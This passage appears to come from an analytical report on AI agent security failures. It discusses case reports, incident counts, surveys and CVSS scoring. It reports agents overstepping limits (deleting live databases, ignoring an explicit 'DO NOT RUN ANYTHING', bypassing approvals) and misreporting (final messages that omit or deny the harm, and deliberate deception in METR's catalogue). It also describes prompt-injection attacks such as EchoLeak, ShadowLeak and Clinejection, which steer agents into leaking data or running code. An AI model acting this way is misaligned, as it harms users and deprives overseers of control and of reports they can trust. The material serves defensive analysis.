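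Abdelwahab replies that a person who runs a command usually knows why, while an agent works from its interpretation of a task, which can drift. Agents also work faster and tend to keep going after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. Railway had a motive to blame its customer's agent, but the details of the PocketOS case fit this description. The token had been sitting in an unrelated file without causing trouble. An employee with a login problem in a test system would be unlikely to search the company's files for a key and use it to delete storage, so the same permissions became more dangerous once an agent could find the token.

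Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that agents make such mistakes more often than people. Individual cases can't settle the question, because they don't show how many similar tasks agents and people completed without doing damage.

Agents also make familiar controls easier to skip. AWS already had a rule that a second person should approve such changes, but the engineers let Kiro act without that approval. Lemkin and Crane both relied on written instructions, which a model can fail to follow. Crane cites another Cursor user, who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands, and a member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug. Crane concludes that the systems receiving an agent's commands must enforce the limits. Amazon's remedy is similar, although Amazon blames the user's settings and Crane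 mainly blames the vendors.

Access control and backups offer much less protection against the false tip. A website that invites tips from the public has to accept them from strangers, and a backup of the site would have preserved the false tip along with the real ones. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access during its internal evaluations. That is reasonable for a test, but an agent that books gym classes or fills in forms needs access to other people's websites.

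## Case reports: attacks on agents and through them

The agents that deleted databases and sent the false police tip made their mistakes without an attacker. Attacks are a better test of the dependence argument, the claim that losing control of an agent exposes its secrets more readily than a leaked secret gives anyone control of the agent. If that is right, most leaks from agents should begin as integrity failures. Testing this requires identifying which property failed first in each case and which one the attack ultimately violated.

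### EchoLeak and two similar flaws

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. In 2025 the security company Aim Security discovered a flaw, known as EchoLeak, that let an outsider steer Copilot by sending an email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the researchers' controlled demonstration, in which Copilot followed text in the email as if it were an instruction, retrieved other data from the organisation, and put that data into a request that the attacker could observe. The user didn't have to click on anything.

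The integrity of Copilot's actions failed first, because it did what a stranger wanted instead of what its user wanted. The only possible harm was a loss of confidentiality, since the attack changed none of the company's emails or documents.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service and reported no known exploitation against customers. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls the attack the first real-world exploit of its kind, though the theft was a demonstration on a real product.

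An earlier flaw in the same product leaked data in a similar way, but only if the user clicked a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how a phishing email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in that link. A researcher reported the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. EchoLeak didn't need the click, which had been a suspicious user's last chance to stop the leak.

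ShadowLeak was a 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions telling the agent to find sensitive messages and send them to the attacker's website. The agent ran on OpenAI's computers, so the outgoing request might never appear in the logs of the user's browser or employer. OpenAI fixed the flaw within about two months of being told about it, and the case does not show that anyone's data was actually stolen.

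All three flaws fit the dependence argument, but they don't show that integrity defences are the only remedy. A rule about where data may go, like the confidentiality rule in CaMeL, could have blocked the outgoing request even after the assistant obeyed the email. Under the narrowest definition of integrity, all three would count as confidentiality failures from start to finish.

### The Binance theft

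On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denied it. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the exchange's own account of the preceding five months:

1. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance found the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who the engineer's colleagues were.
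2. In September, someone posing as a project director at a company that didn't exist contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several rounds of interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer, together with one of Binance's internal AI tools, to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
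4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets.

Within four minutes, the script had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. The thieves then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies. Unauthorised withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). That works out at about $1.6 billion an hour.

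The first integrity failure came in June, when the tampered tool infected a computer. The attackers learned information from that computer, a loss of confidentiality that may have helped them choose their next target. The malware in September was another integrity failure, and the theft of credentials was another loss of confidentiality. The transfers were unauthorised actions, so the final harm was a failure in the integrity of actions, but the attackers needed secrets to cause it.

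### How much of the loss the AI tool explains

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element in this attack was the victim's AI tool, not the attacker's. The rest was a tampered package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, none of which, Segal said, required a model.

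Cybore sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews. But the sequence of events Binance describes supports the point. The AI tool appears only in the third step, and a script using stolen credentials took the money. Makhana Mornings' *Binance incident report* (2026) notes that Binance's findings don't establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft.

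The tool's share of the loss depends on what the attackers would have done without it. Let *L* be the total loss and *w* the chance that they would have reached the wallet developers' systems some other way and gone on to steal just as much. The expected loss due to the tool is then

Δ*L* = (1 − *w*) × *L*

The tool accounts for about $630 million if *w* was 0.9 and about $5 billion if it was 0.2. A group that already controlled an engineer's computer and had spent months studying the team probably had other routes, which suggests a high *w*. But the attackers chose this route, so it may have been easier or less conspicuous.

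The same calculation applies to every other step the thieves needed. If they could not have succeeded without the overly broad permission, then that permission also accounts for the whole $6.3 billion. Shares calculated this way can add up to far more than 100%, so a large share for the AI tool wouldn't make the other weaknesses less important.

It also matters how the attackers used the tool. They may have tricked the model, as the attacker did in EchoLeak, or given it orders from the computer of an engineer who was entitled to use it. In the second case, the model could have worked as designed, and better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. Limits on what the tool could reach would have helped in both cases.

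### What happened to the stolen money

Some of the stolen money was in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of the dollar. The companies that issue them can freeze them. Tether and Circle, the two main issuers, froze more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm (Chowdhary, 2026, *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*). By 3 November, Binance counted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the loss, as frozen or intercepted.

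No company can freeze bitcoin or ether in the same way. According to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic estimated on 20 November that $2.35 billion was still in addresses linked to the theft, mostly in these two currencies. The thieves had also put bitcoin worth $149 million through services that make funds harder to trace. Elliptic saw few signs that they had turned the proceeds into cash.

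Freezing stolen funds doesn't return them to their owner. On 12 November, the FBI said it had seized or restrained more than $1.2 billion of the frozen funds. ABC News' *US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026) explains that a judge normally decides who has a valid claim in such cases. One independent investigator estimated that $32 million had been recovered, about 0.5% of the loss, but that sum remained locked until the members of a blockchain organisation voted to release it. As of 22 November, Binance hadn't confirmed getting any money back.

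By mid-November Binance had replaced all the stolen assets from its own money and its insurance funds. In the terms used earlier, this is compensation rather than restoration, because it moved the loss from the customers to Binance. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, reports that Binance also rebuilt its systems and retired the affected engineers' credentials. These steps could secure the systems again but could not reverse a transfer.

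The theft therefore fits poorly with the view that owners can repair lost integrity. Binance's chances of recovering the money depended on which currency the thieves took and how quickly other companies acted. Even so, Binance could repay its customers in full, a remedy that would not have worked for leaked identity documents.

### Cline: an altered release of a coding agent

A software supply-chain attack tampers with a program before it reaches its users. In February 2026, one affected Cline, a widely used open-source coding agent.

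Cline's developers used a separate agent, Anthropic's model Claude, to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on the project's public page. In *Clinejection* (9 February 2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a hostile report could make this agent run an outsider's code, and that the outsider could then reach the keys Cline used to publish new versions. According to Khan, someone else used the method to obtain the keys after he published it.

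Cline removed the vulnerable agent soon after Khan's post and tried to cancel the exposed keys. But its developers deleted the wrong key, and the attacker still had one that worked. On 17 February, the attacker used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

According to Cline's security advisory, the attacker added a single instruction to the release, which installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's computer. OpenClaw isn't malware, but it can have wide access to a computer's files and accounts, and these users hadn't asked for it. People downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline replaced it.

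Cline published a clean version, withdrew the altered one and cancelled the right key. It also changed its publishing process to use short-lived credentials, which are less useful to a thief. Updating Cline didn't remove OpenClaw, so anyone who had installed the altered version had to find and uninstall OpenClaw themselves.

The attack began with an integrity failure, because an outsider could steer the sorting agent. The publishing key then leaked, which was a confidentiality failure, and the attacker used it to alter the software, which was a second integrity failure. The step from integrity to confidentiality fits the dependence argument, and the step back to integrity falls under that argument's exception for stolen credentials. If Cline had cancelled the right key at once, the leak would have been harmless.

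The damage was small because the attacker chose a mild payload. The same release could have carried a program that stole passwords or deleted files, and installing a clean version of Cline would not have undone the theft or restored the files.

### Moltbook: a leak that came first

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which post and comment while their human owners watch. Within days of its launch in January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that its database was open to anyone on the internet. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* (February 2026) reports that the exposed data included 1.5 million access keys, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents. Some of the messages contained keys to other services, including OpenAI's.

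The database lacked the rules that should have limited who could read each record, so no one had to steer an agent to get any of this. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, had said that AI wrote all of the site's code, so an AI model may have helped cause the leak through the code it wrote, rather than by being hijacked as an agent.

The exposure of the agents' keys was a confidentiality failure that then put integrity at risk. Anyone holding an agent's key could post in its name. A hostile post could have served as a prompt injection against the agents that read it, and some owners had given their agents access to email or files. The keys alone wouldn't have opened those owners' inboxes, but an attacker could have used them to send instructions to agents that had access.

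The missing rules also let outsiders write to the database. Wiz's researchers confirmed that they could edit existing posts, even after Moltbook's first repair had blocked access to the private data. An attacker therefore didn't need the keys to change what agents read. This makes Moltbook a less pure example of a leak leading to an integrity failure, since one mistake compromised both confidentiality and integrity.

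Wiz found that the 1.5 million agents had only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each, so the case was smaller than the headline figure suggests. Wiz's post describes what an attacker could have done and does not report an actual attack. Moltbook closed the gaps within hours of Wiz's first message. It also reset the agents' keys, which made any stolen copies useless, but it could not invalidate copies of the email addresses and private messages.

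### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Unlike in the other cases, the agents carried out the attack. They got in through third-party software, and Cathedral said they reached salary records and internal messages.

*AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion. The company said the intrusion exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It also said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

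Both sides agree that the agents got in, but they disagree about how serious the breach was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. Each has an interest in its own version, since a startup that sells security benefits if the breach seems serious, while a company that holds customers' data benefits if it seems minor.

The reported harm was a loss of confidentiality: from Anthropic's point of view, outsiders had read information without permission. Cathedral's agents could act through tools, but they did what Cathedral intended, so for Cathedral there was no integrity failure. The case counts against the idea that an AI system's ability to act mainly threatens integrity. Agents that can work through a company's systems in hours can also make ordinary data theft faster and cheaper.

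Almost every break-in to a computer system involves an unauthorised entry. If supporters of the integrity thesis counted the agents' entry as an integrity failure for that reason, they would again settle the comparison by definition.

Anthropic can close the route the agents took, but the lasting harm depends on what Cathedral's researchers do with any copies of the files. A victim is much better off if researchers delete the copies than if criminals sell them, even if both groups read the same files.

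### First failure and final harm

| Case | What failed first | Final harm | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Integrity of actions | Possible loss of confidentiality; no known victim | Microsoft fixed the flaw; nobody could have recalled a leak |
| ShadowLeak | Integrity of actions | Possible loss of confidentiality; no known victim | OpenAI fixed the flaw; nobody could have recalled a leak |
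| Binance | Integrity of software | Unauthorised transfers of about $6.3 billion | About 45% frozen; customers compensated; no confirmed return to Binance |
| Cline | Integrity of actions | Altered software on users' computers | Clean version within hours; users had to remove OpenClaw |
| Moltbook | Confidentiality, with integrity exposed by the same mistake | Exposed keys, email addresses and messages | Keys replaced; the rest can't be made secret again |
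| Cathedral and Anthropic | Confidentiality | Disclosure of business and customer data | Depends on what happens to any copies |

Leaks "from agents" began as integrity failures when the agent itself gave the data away, as in EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the 2024 Copilot flaw, because someone had steered the agent first. When the data sat in a database or business system, as in the Moltbook and Anthropic cases, a thief could take it without steering the victim's agents. A company could therefore make its agents perfectly resistant to hostile text and still lose the keys those agents use.

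These six cases show that each route exists, but not how common it is. Security researchers demonstrated EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. They tend to look for new ways to steer an assistant, so their findings usually begin with an integrity failure. An exposed database is an old kind of mistake, and Moltbook's drew attention partly because the site was already famous. The money lost is also a poor guide, because Binance accounts for nearly all of it, and a different judgement about the role of its AI tool would change the total by billions of dollars.

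Larger collections of incidents can reduce these problems, but only if they record causes as well as harms. The official vulnerability records list EchoLeak as an information disclosure, which correctly describes its possible harm. Anyone counting cases by that label would classify it as a confidentiality failure and miss that a hijacked assistant made the leak possible.

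## Incident counts and surveys: how often each kind of failure is reported

In most collections of real incidents, AI agents delete or damage data far more often than they leak it. But leaks are the most common failure in a survey of companies and in security researchers' demonstrations of prompt injection. Much of the difference comes from who collected the cases and which failures they could see.

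### Cyera's count of incidents without an attacker

Cyera, a data security vendor, published one of the most direct comparisons in May 2026. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) analysed 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. The records came from sources such as the security press, online forums and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The researchers used the model Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand.

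They verified 344 incidents as relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm with no attacker involved, as in the PocketOS deletion and the AWS outage. They describe three categories:

- 137 cases of real-world damage, such as deleted data or lost money
- 59 cases in which an agent exceeded its permissions, bypassed a safeguard or had no proper limits
- 22 cases of exposed data or secrets

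Damage therefore outnumbers exposure by about six to one. But the categories add up to 218, which is 30 more than the 188 cases. Some cases may belong to two categories, though Halamish and Tokarev don't say so. Their text and their bar chart also divide the damage differently:

| Type of damage | Text | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion and destruction of code | 65 | 69 |
| Service disruption | 30 | 30 |
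| Hidden corruption | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

The number of exposures also changes, from 22 in the category list to 18 later in the text. None of these discrepancies is large enough to put exposure ahead of damage, but they make the counts for the smaller categories unreliable.

The definition of integrity affects the comparison more. If we leave out service disruptions, which are losses of availability, the figures in the text give 107 integrity failures, about five for every exposure. Verizon's scheme also counts deletion as a loss of availability, which leaves only 42, about two for every exposure. Hidden corruption alone is about as common as exposure.

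The count also gives every incident the same weight. One exposure involved a Sears customer service chatbot and 3.7 million customer records, and could harm millions of people. It counts the same as an incident in which a coding agent displayed secret keys in a developer's terminal, which might harm nobody.

### Why six to one is not a ratio of risk

A failure enters a public count only if someone notices it and someone then publishes it. If *n* is the true number of failures of one kind, *d* the chance that someone notices each one, and *u* the chance that a noticed failure becomes public, the expected count is

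*C* = *n* × *d* × *u*

Suppose, using invented percentages, that 10% of damage cases become public but only 1% of exposures do. Cyera's 137 damage cases and 22 exposures would then represent about 1,370 and 2,200 actual cases, so exposure would be more common.

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files and examined the effects in 207. Unwanted writes made up 44%, deletions 39% and leaked secrets 17%, so changes to data outnumbered leaks by about five to one, close to Cyera's ratio.

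In the reports that showed whether and when the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% never noticed. Security researchers reported the unnoticed cases, which typically involved the theft of login credentials. The true share of unnoticed cases must be higher, because nobody reports a failure that neither the user nor a researcher notices.

Zhong and colleagues also found that 40% of cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable, including 23% in which the owner lost everything affected. Leaks probably account for only some of these cases. Many of the victims were individuals with no backup, so the claim that owners can restore altered data holds better for well-run companies than for people using personal computers.

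Some kinds of failure are also more likely to be made public than others. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. A developer who loses files can complain there within minutes, but a company that leaks customer data has legal and commercial reasons to say little publicly.

Low visibility hides some integrity failures as well as leaks. Halamish and Tokarev write that their data almost certainly undercounts failures that leave no trace, and they expect hidden corruption to grow as agents improve. Correcting for visibility would add both leaks and hidden integrity failures to the count. Deletions would become a smaller share of the total, but it isn't clear whether integrity failures as a whole would.

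The 188 cases also deliberately exclude attacks. Attackers often want to steal data, so a count that excludes attacks is likely to contain fewer leaks. The count has no denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents completed. Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to agents receiving more freedom to act. Wider use and more press interest could also have contributed.

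### Real harm and demonstrated attacks

A newer academic count, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), separates harm in real use from attacks that researchers demonstrated. The team collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026 and checked them against company statements, security advisories and other detailed sources. They corrected 76 records and found two that the sources contradicted, including the supposed deletion of a Swedish television series. Their selection rules left 199 incidents, including 72 with real harm and 89 demonstrations on commercial products. Of those demonstrations, 76 used prompt injection.

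| | Harm in real use | Demonstrated prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 72 | 76 |
| Disclosure of data | 10 | 44 |
| Loss of data | 32 | Not listed separately |
| Unauthorised changes to systems | Not listed separately | 27 |

Data loss was about three times as common as disclosure in real use, while disclosure was more common than unauthorised change in the demonstrations. Only two of the 72 real cases involved prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker. The counts fit three explanations: researchers may prefer to demonstrate leaks, criminals may seldom use prompt injection, or victims may not notice when criminals use it.

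The selection rules also exclude some kinds of leak. Wang, Alam and colleagues included an incident only if an action the agent chose had caused the harm, which would rule out an exposed database like Moltbook's. They also excluded agents with malicious owners, which would rule out some thefts listed on the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page. It lists reports of attackers using their own agents to steal medical records in Argentina, government personnel records in Taiwan and emergency dispatch records in Taipei. As in the Cathedral case, the agents did what their users wanted.

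Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents in simulations to test what caused them. For the Replit deletion, they created a project whose software tests wiped the live database, and a control version whose tests used a temporary one. Across the simulations, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and at most 1% of runs without it.

These figures are rates, so they are more informative than a count of news stories. Depending on the model, 20% to 31% of simulated runs without an attacker ended in harm, compared with 0% to 28% of those with hostile instructions and 49% to 73% of those with malicious add-ons. But the researchers chose situations that had already gone wrong somewhere, so the rates don't show how often agents encounter such hazards in ordinary work.

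Owners may miss some failures because agents don't always report them. In the simulations with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs, so an owner who relied on those messages would have missed more than half of the failures.

### How much a database depends on its sources

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records, of which 184 involve real harm. The choice of sources strongly affects such a count: 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker caused real harm, but only 5 of the 285 records from security disclosures and research demonstrations did. The registry classifies EchoLeak as demonstrated rather than real harm.

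For their main analysis, Kumar and colleagues used 336 records in which a system built on generative AI took the action. Real harm occurred in 24% of these. A single research website was the first source for 75 of the records, and excluding those raised the share with real harm to 31%. Excluding records from the ten largest sources raised it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail. They disclose a conflict of interest, which is that their employer sells security products for agents.

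Even large public incident databases omit many of the cases found in others. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared two leading databases, counting only incidents with "agent" in the title. One had 20 and the other 16, but only six appeared in both.

The AI Incident Database's summaries are too small and selective to show whether integrity or confidentiality failures are more common. For February to April 2026, the database grouped seven incidents as failures of agents in ordinary work (AI Incident Database, 2026). At least four were deletions, including the PocketOS incident and the deletion of a folder holding 15 years of family photos.

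Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 new entries for May to July and places 11 of them in a group for agents, cybersecurity and misuse. The group includes both confidentiality and integrity failures. In one case, advice from an agent at Meta reportedly exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't allowed to see it, and in another, someone reportedly induced a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in cryptocurrency. Atherton warns that such groups don't measure how often harms occur. For example, the same batch contains many entries about Kosovo because Atherton decided to search for older cases there.

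The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes, including privacy and cyberattacks. It tracks each theme's share of press coverage, which can rise while the number of incidents falls.

### METR's catalogue of deliberate overreach

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, took 18 cases from its own tests of models' abilities and 24 from public documents. Companies shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post.

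METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to hide its actions. Both scores have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Within each tier, a model ranks overreach by how hard the same act would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

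Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent's steps could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

The catalogue can't show whether integrity or confidentiality failures are more common. Every case in it is by definition a failure in the integrity of actions, because the agent went against its user's intentions. The catalogue also includes only cases where the agent knowingly overstepped, so it leaves out unwitting leaks and mistakes such as deleting a live database that the agent believed was a test copy.

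METR judged more than 100 solutions in its tests to be cheating, but included only the most interesting ones from a quick review. It also left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Many public accounts gave few details, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. Anthropic's large share of the public cases may be due only to Anthropic publishing more about its models' failures.

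### Surveys of companies

Surveys can reach incidents that companies never made public. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) presents answers that the industry body collected from 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Of these, 65% reported at least one incident involving an AI agent in the past year. The Cloud Security Alliance gives this breakdown of the effects:

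- Data exposure: 61%
- Operational disruption: 43%
- Financial losses: 35%

Respondents could evidently report more than one effect, since the figures add up to 139%. Exposure comes first, the reverse of Cyera's result, but Cyera counts incidents, while the survey counts companies that experienced each effect. A company with twenty deletions and one leak would add twenty deletions and one leak to Cyera's count, but only one of each to the survey's.

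The breakdown has no category for altered or deleted data. A wiped database might count as disruption, a financial loss or both, and silently corrupted records might not fit anywhere. "Exposure" can also include data that was left open but never read by an outsider.

Token Security, which sells identity security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Respondents said that every incident they reported had a material effect on the business, which suggests that they left out minor incidents or that the questions led them to report mainly serious ones. Respondents can also report only incidents they know about, and 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in their organisations in the past year.

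Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, which the agent security company Zenity commissioned, found that 47% of organisations had had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The gap of 18 percentage points between the two surveys shows how much such figures depend on the sample and the wording. In the Zenity survey, 53% said agents had exceeded their intended permissions, which is a failure in the integrity of actions but may not have done any damage.

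### What a fair comparison would need

Each incident record would need to show which property failed first, what harm followed, whether an attacker was involved, how long discovery took, how much money was lost and how much the owner recovered. Public sources rarely include all this. Kumar and colleagues couldn't establish the agent's tool access for any of their 487 records, and had too little information on reversibility or financial loss to analyse either.

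Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public incident reports leave out useful but sensitive information, such as an agent's reasoning and browser history. Without it, an investigator may not be able to tell whether hostile text steered the agent or the agent made its own mistake.

To find unnoticed incidents, companies would have to audit a random sample of all agent tasks, including those that seemed to go well, because better records of known incidents wouldn't reveal them. Auditors would need to check where data went as well as what changed, or they would miss leaks again. The sample would have to be large. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 tasks, auditors would need to check about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

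The audit would then have to multiply each failure's frequency by its cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent wrongly deletes a file once in 1,000 tasks, costing $50 each time, and leaks a customer's data once in 100,000 tasks, costing $10,000 each time. Deletions would be 100 times as common, but leaks would cost twice as much on average, at 10 cents per task compared with 5 cents.

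## How security standards and government guidance weight the three properties

Nobody yet has the data to compare the harm from agents' leaks with the harm from their wrong actions, but standards bodies and governments have had to set priorities anyway. Most general security standards don't put confidentiality, integrity or availability first and let each system's owner decide which matters most. Guidance for industrial machinery does set an order, with confidentiality near the bottom. The newest government guidance on agents stresses whether anyone can reverse an action, which isn't the same as putting integrity first.

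### The highest of three ratings

Under FIPS 199, the source of the US government's definitions of the three properties, federal agencies also rate how much harm the loss of each property could do. Low means a limited adverse effect, moderate a serious one, and high a severe or catastrophic one. Agencies write the result like this:

{(confidentiality, *c*), (integrity, *i*), (availability, *a*)}

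FIPS 199 gives the example of a power plant control system. Its sensor readings need no confidentiality but rate high for integrity and availability, while its administrative records rate low for all three. Taking the higher rating for each property, the system rates low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because disclosing details of how the system works could do more harm than disclosing the readings.

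A companion standard from 2006, FIPS 200, reduces the three ratings to one:

overall level = max(*c*, *i*, *a*)

The power plant's system is therefore high-impact. In another example, FIPS 199 rates a police organisation's investigative files high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability, so a system that holds them is also high-impact. The owners of both systems start from the same list of safeguards, but they can relax some that protect only a lower-rated property.

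This formula treats the three properties equally, and the overall level can hide changes that matter for agents. Suppose an agency's records assistant already rates high for confidentiality. Giving it tools to alter and delete records might raise its integrity rating from low to high, but its overall level would stay the same. The rules for US military and intelligence systems keep the three ratings separate, so the change would be visible there.

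### Are agents like industrial control systems?

NIST's guide to operational technology, SP 800-82, covers computers that run physical processes, such as those in power stations, pipelines and factories. It puts human safety first and availability ahead of confidentiality. A control system that stops without warning can damage equipment or injure people, so operators often can't restart one just to install a security update. Even a password prompt could be dangerous if it delays an operator in an emergency. Confidentiality matters less because data such as the pressure in a pipe is rarely worth stealing and is soon out of date.

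An agent that opens valves or drives a car fits this description well. But most of the agents in the case reports wrote software or did office work. Such agents can read emails, customer records and access keys, which are worth stealing.

Stopping an office agent is also usually safe. If a coding agent halts, its user loses some time, whereas PocketOS lost its database because an agent kept going after it hit a login problem. The agent's own availability should usually rank last in such cases, though that ranking would be reckless at a power plant. The comparison with control systems therefore gives a reason to stop an agent when its next action might be wrong, but little reason to give confidentiality less weight.

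### The CVSS formula

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives software flaws a severity score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the base score assumes a reasonable worst case across the environments where people use the software.

Version 3.1 rates a flaw's impact on confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*) as none, low or high, worth 0, 0.22 and 0.56. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* combines the three like this:

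*b* = 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)

This has the same form as the chance that at least one of three independent events happens. One high impact gives 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91, so each further impact adds less than the one before.

The next step depends on "scope", which means whether exploiting the flaw affects anything beyond the component that contains it. If it does, the formulas are:

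Impact = 7.52 × (*b* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*b* − 0.02)¹⁵

Score = 1.08 × (Impact + *E*), up to a maximum of 10

*E* measures how easy the flaw is to exploit. It is about 3.887 for a flaw that an attacker can easily exploit over a network, with no account and no help from the victim. The final score rounds up to one decimal place.

EchoLeak, the flaw that let an outsider's email make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, shows how this works. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces Microsoft's rating: high impact on confidentiality, low on integrity, none on availability, and a change of scope. So:

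*b* = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.6568

Impact = 4.717

Score = 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) = 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3

If a similar flaw let the attacker alter the company's documents freely but read only a little, its impact would be low on confidentiality and high on integrity. The middle of the first line would become 0.78 × 0.44, and the score would still be 9.3, because the base score gives a severe leak and a severe corruption of data the same weight.

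### Two ratings for one flaw

The same record contains a second rating of EchoLeak, from the US National Vulnerability Database, which gives the flaw a high impact on confidentiality, none on integrity, and no change of scope, for a score of 7.5. Adding a low integrity impact alone would raise that score to 8.2. The change of scope accounts for the rest of the gap between the two ratings.

The two ratings therefore differ on whether EchoLeak harmed integrity at all. CVSS rates the consequences of an attack, so an earlier failure that causes a leak may add nothing to the integrity rating. In EchoLeak, the earlier failure was that Copilot followed a stranger's instructions.

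This limits what CVSS scores can show about the dependence argument. A flaw that gives an attacker full control of an agent does score higher than one that only leaks data, because it can harm all three properties. High impacts on all three give 9.8, while a high impact on confidentiality alone gives 7.5, assuming no change of scope and the same ease of attack. But the extra points are for the additional kinds of harm. A flaw with the same three impacts would score 9.8 whether it began with a hijacked agent or a stolen password, provided it was as easy to exploit.

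The record also includes CISA's assessment of EchoLeak, which uses a simpler scheme and rates the flaw's technical impact as "total". That rating covers both total control of the software's behaviour and total disclosure of the information on the system, so it does not distinguish between the two.

### Adjusting the score for a particular system

Owners can change the balance for their own systems. FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 describes three security requirements, one for each property, which an owner can set to low, medium or high. These multiply the impacts by 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Writing the multipliers as *r*, the first line of the calculation becomes:

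*b*′ = 1 − (1 − *r*꜀*C*)(1 − *r*ᵢ*I*)(1 − *r*ₐ*A*), up to a maximum of 0.915

A firm whose agent reads mostly public documents but maintains the payment records might set the integrity requirement to high and the confidentiality requirement to low. With Microsoft's ratings for EchoLeak, *b*′ then falls to 0.5176 and the score drops to 8.2. If the confidentiality and integrity impacts are swapped, *b*′ rises to 0.8576 and the score reaches the maximum of 10. A clinic whose agent reads medical histories but can change very little might choose the opposite settings, which would give EchoLeak a 10 and the swapped version an 8.2.

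| Impact of the flaw | Neither property favoured | Integrity high, confidentiality low | Confidentiality high, integrity low |
|---|---|---|---|
| High on confidentiality, low on integrity (EchoLeak) | 9.3 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| Low on confidentiality, high on integrity (swapped) | 9.3 | 10.0 | 8.2 |

These scores leave out the optional adjustments for whether working attack code and a fix exist. A firm could use different settings for two agents that run on the same model. The published base score reflects none of this, because its publishers don't know what each customer's agent can reach.

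### Recovery, safety and accidents

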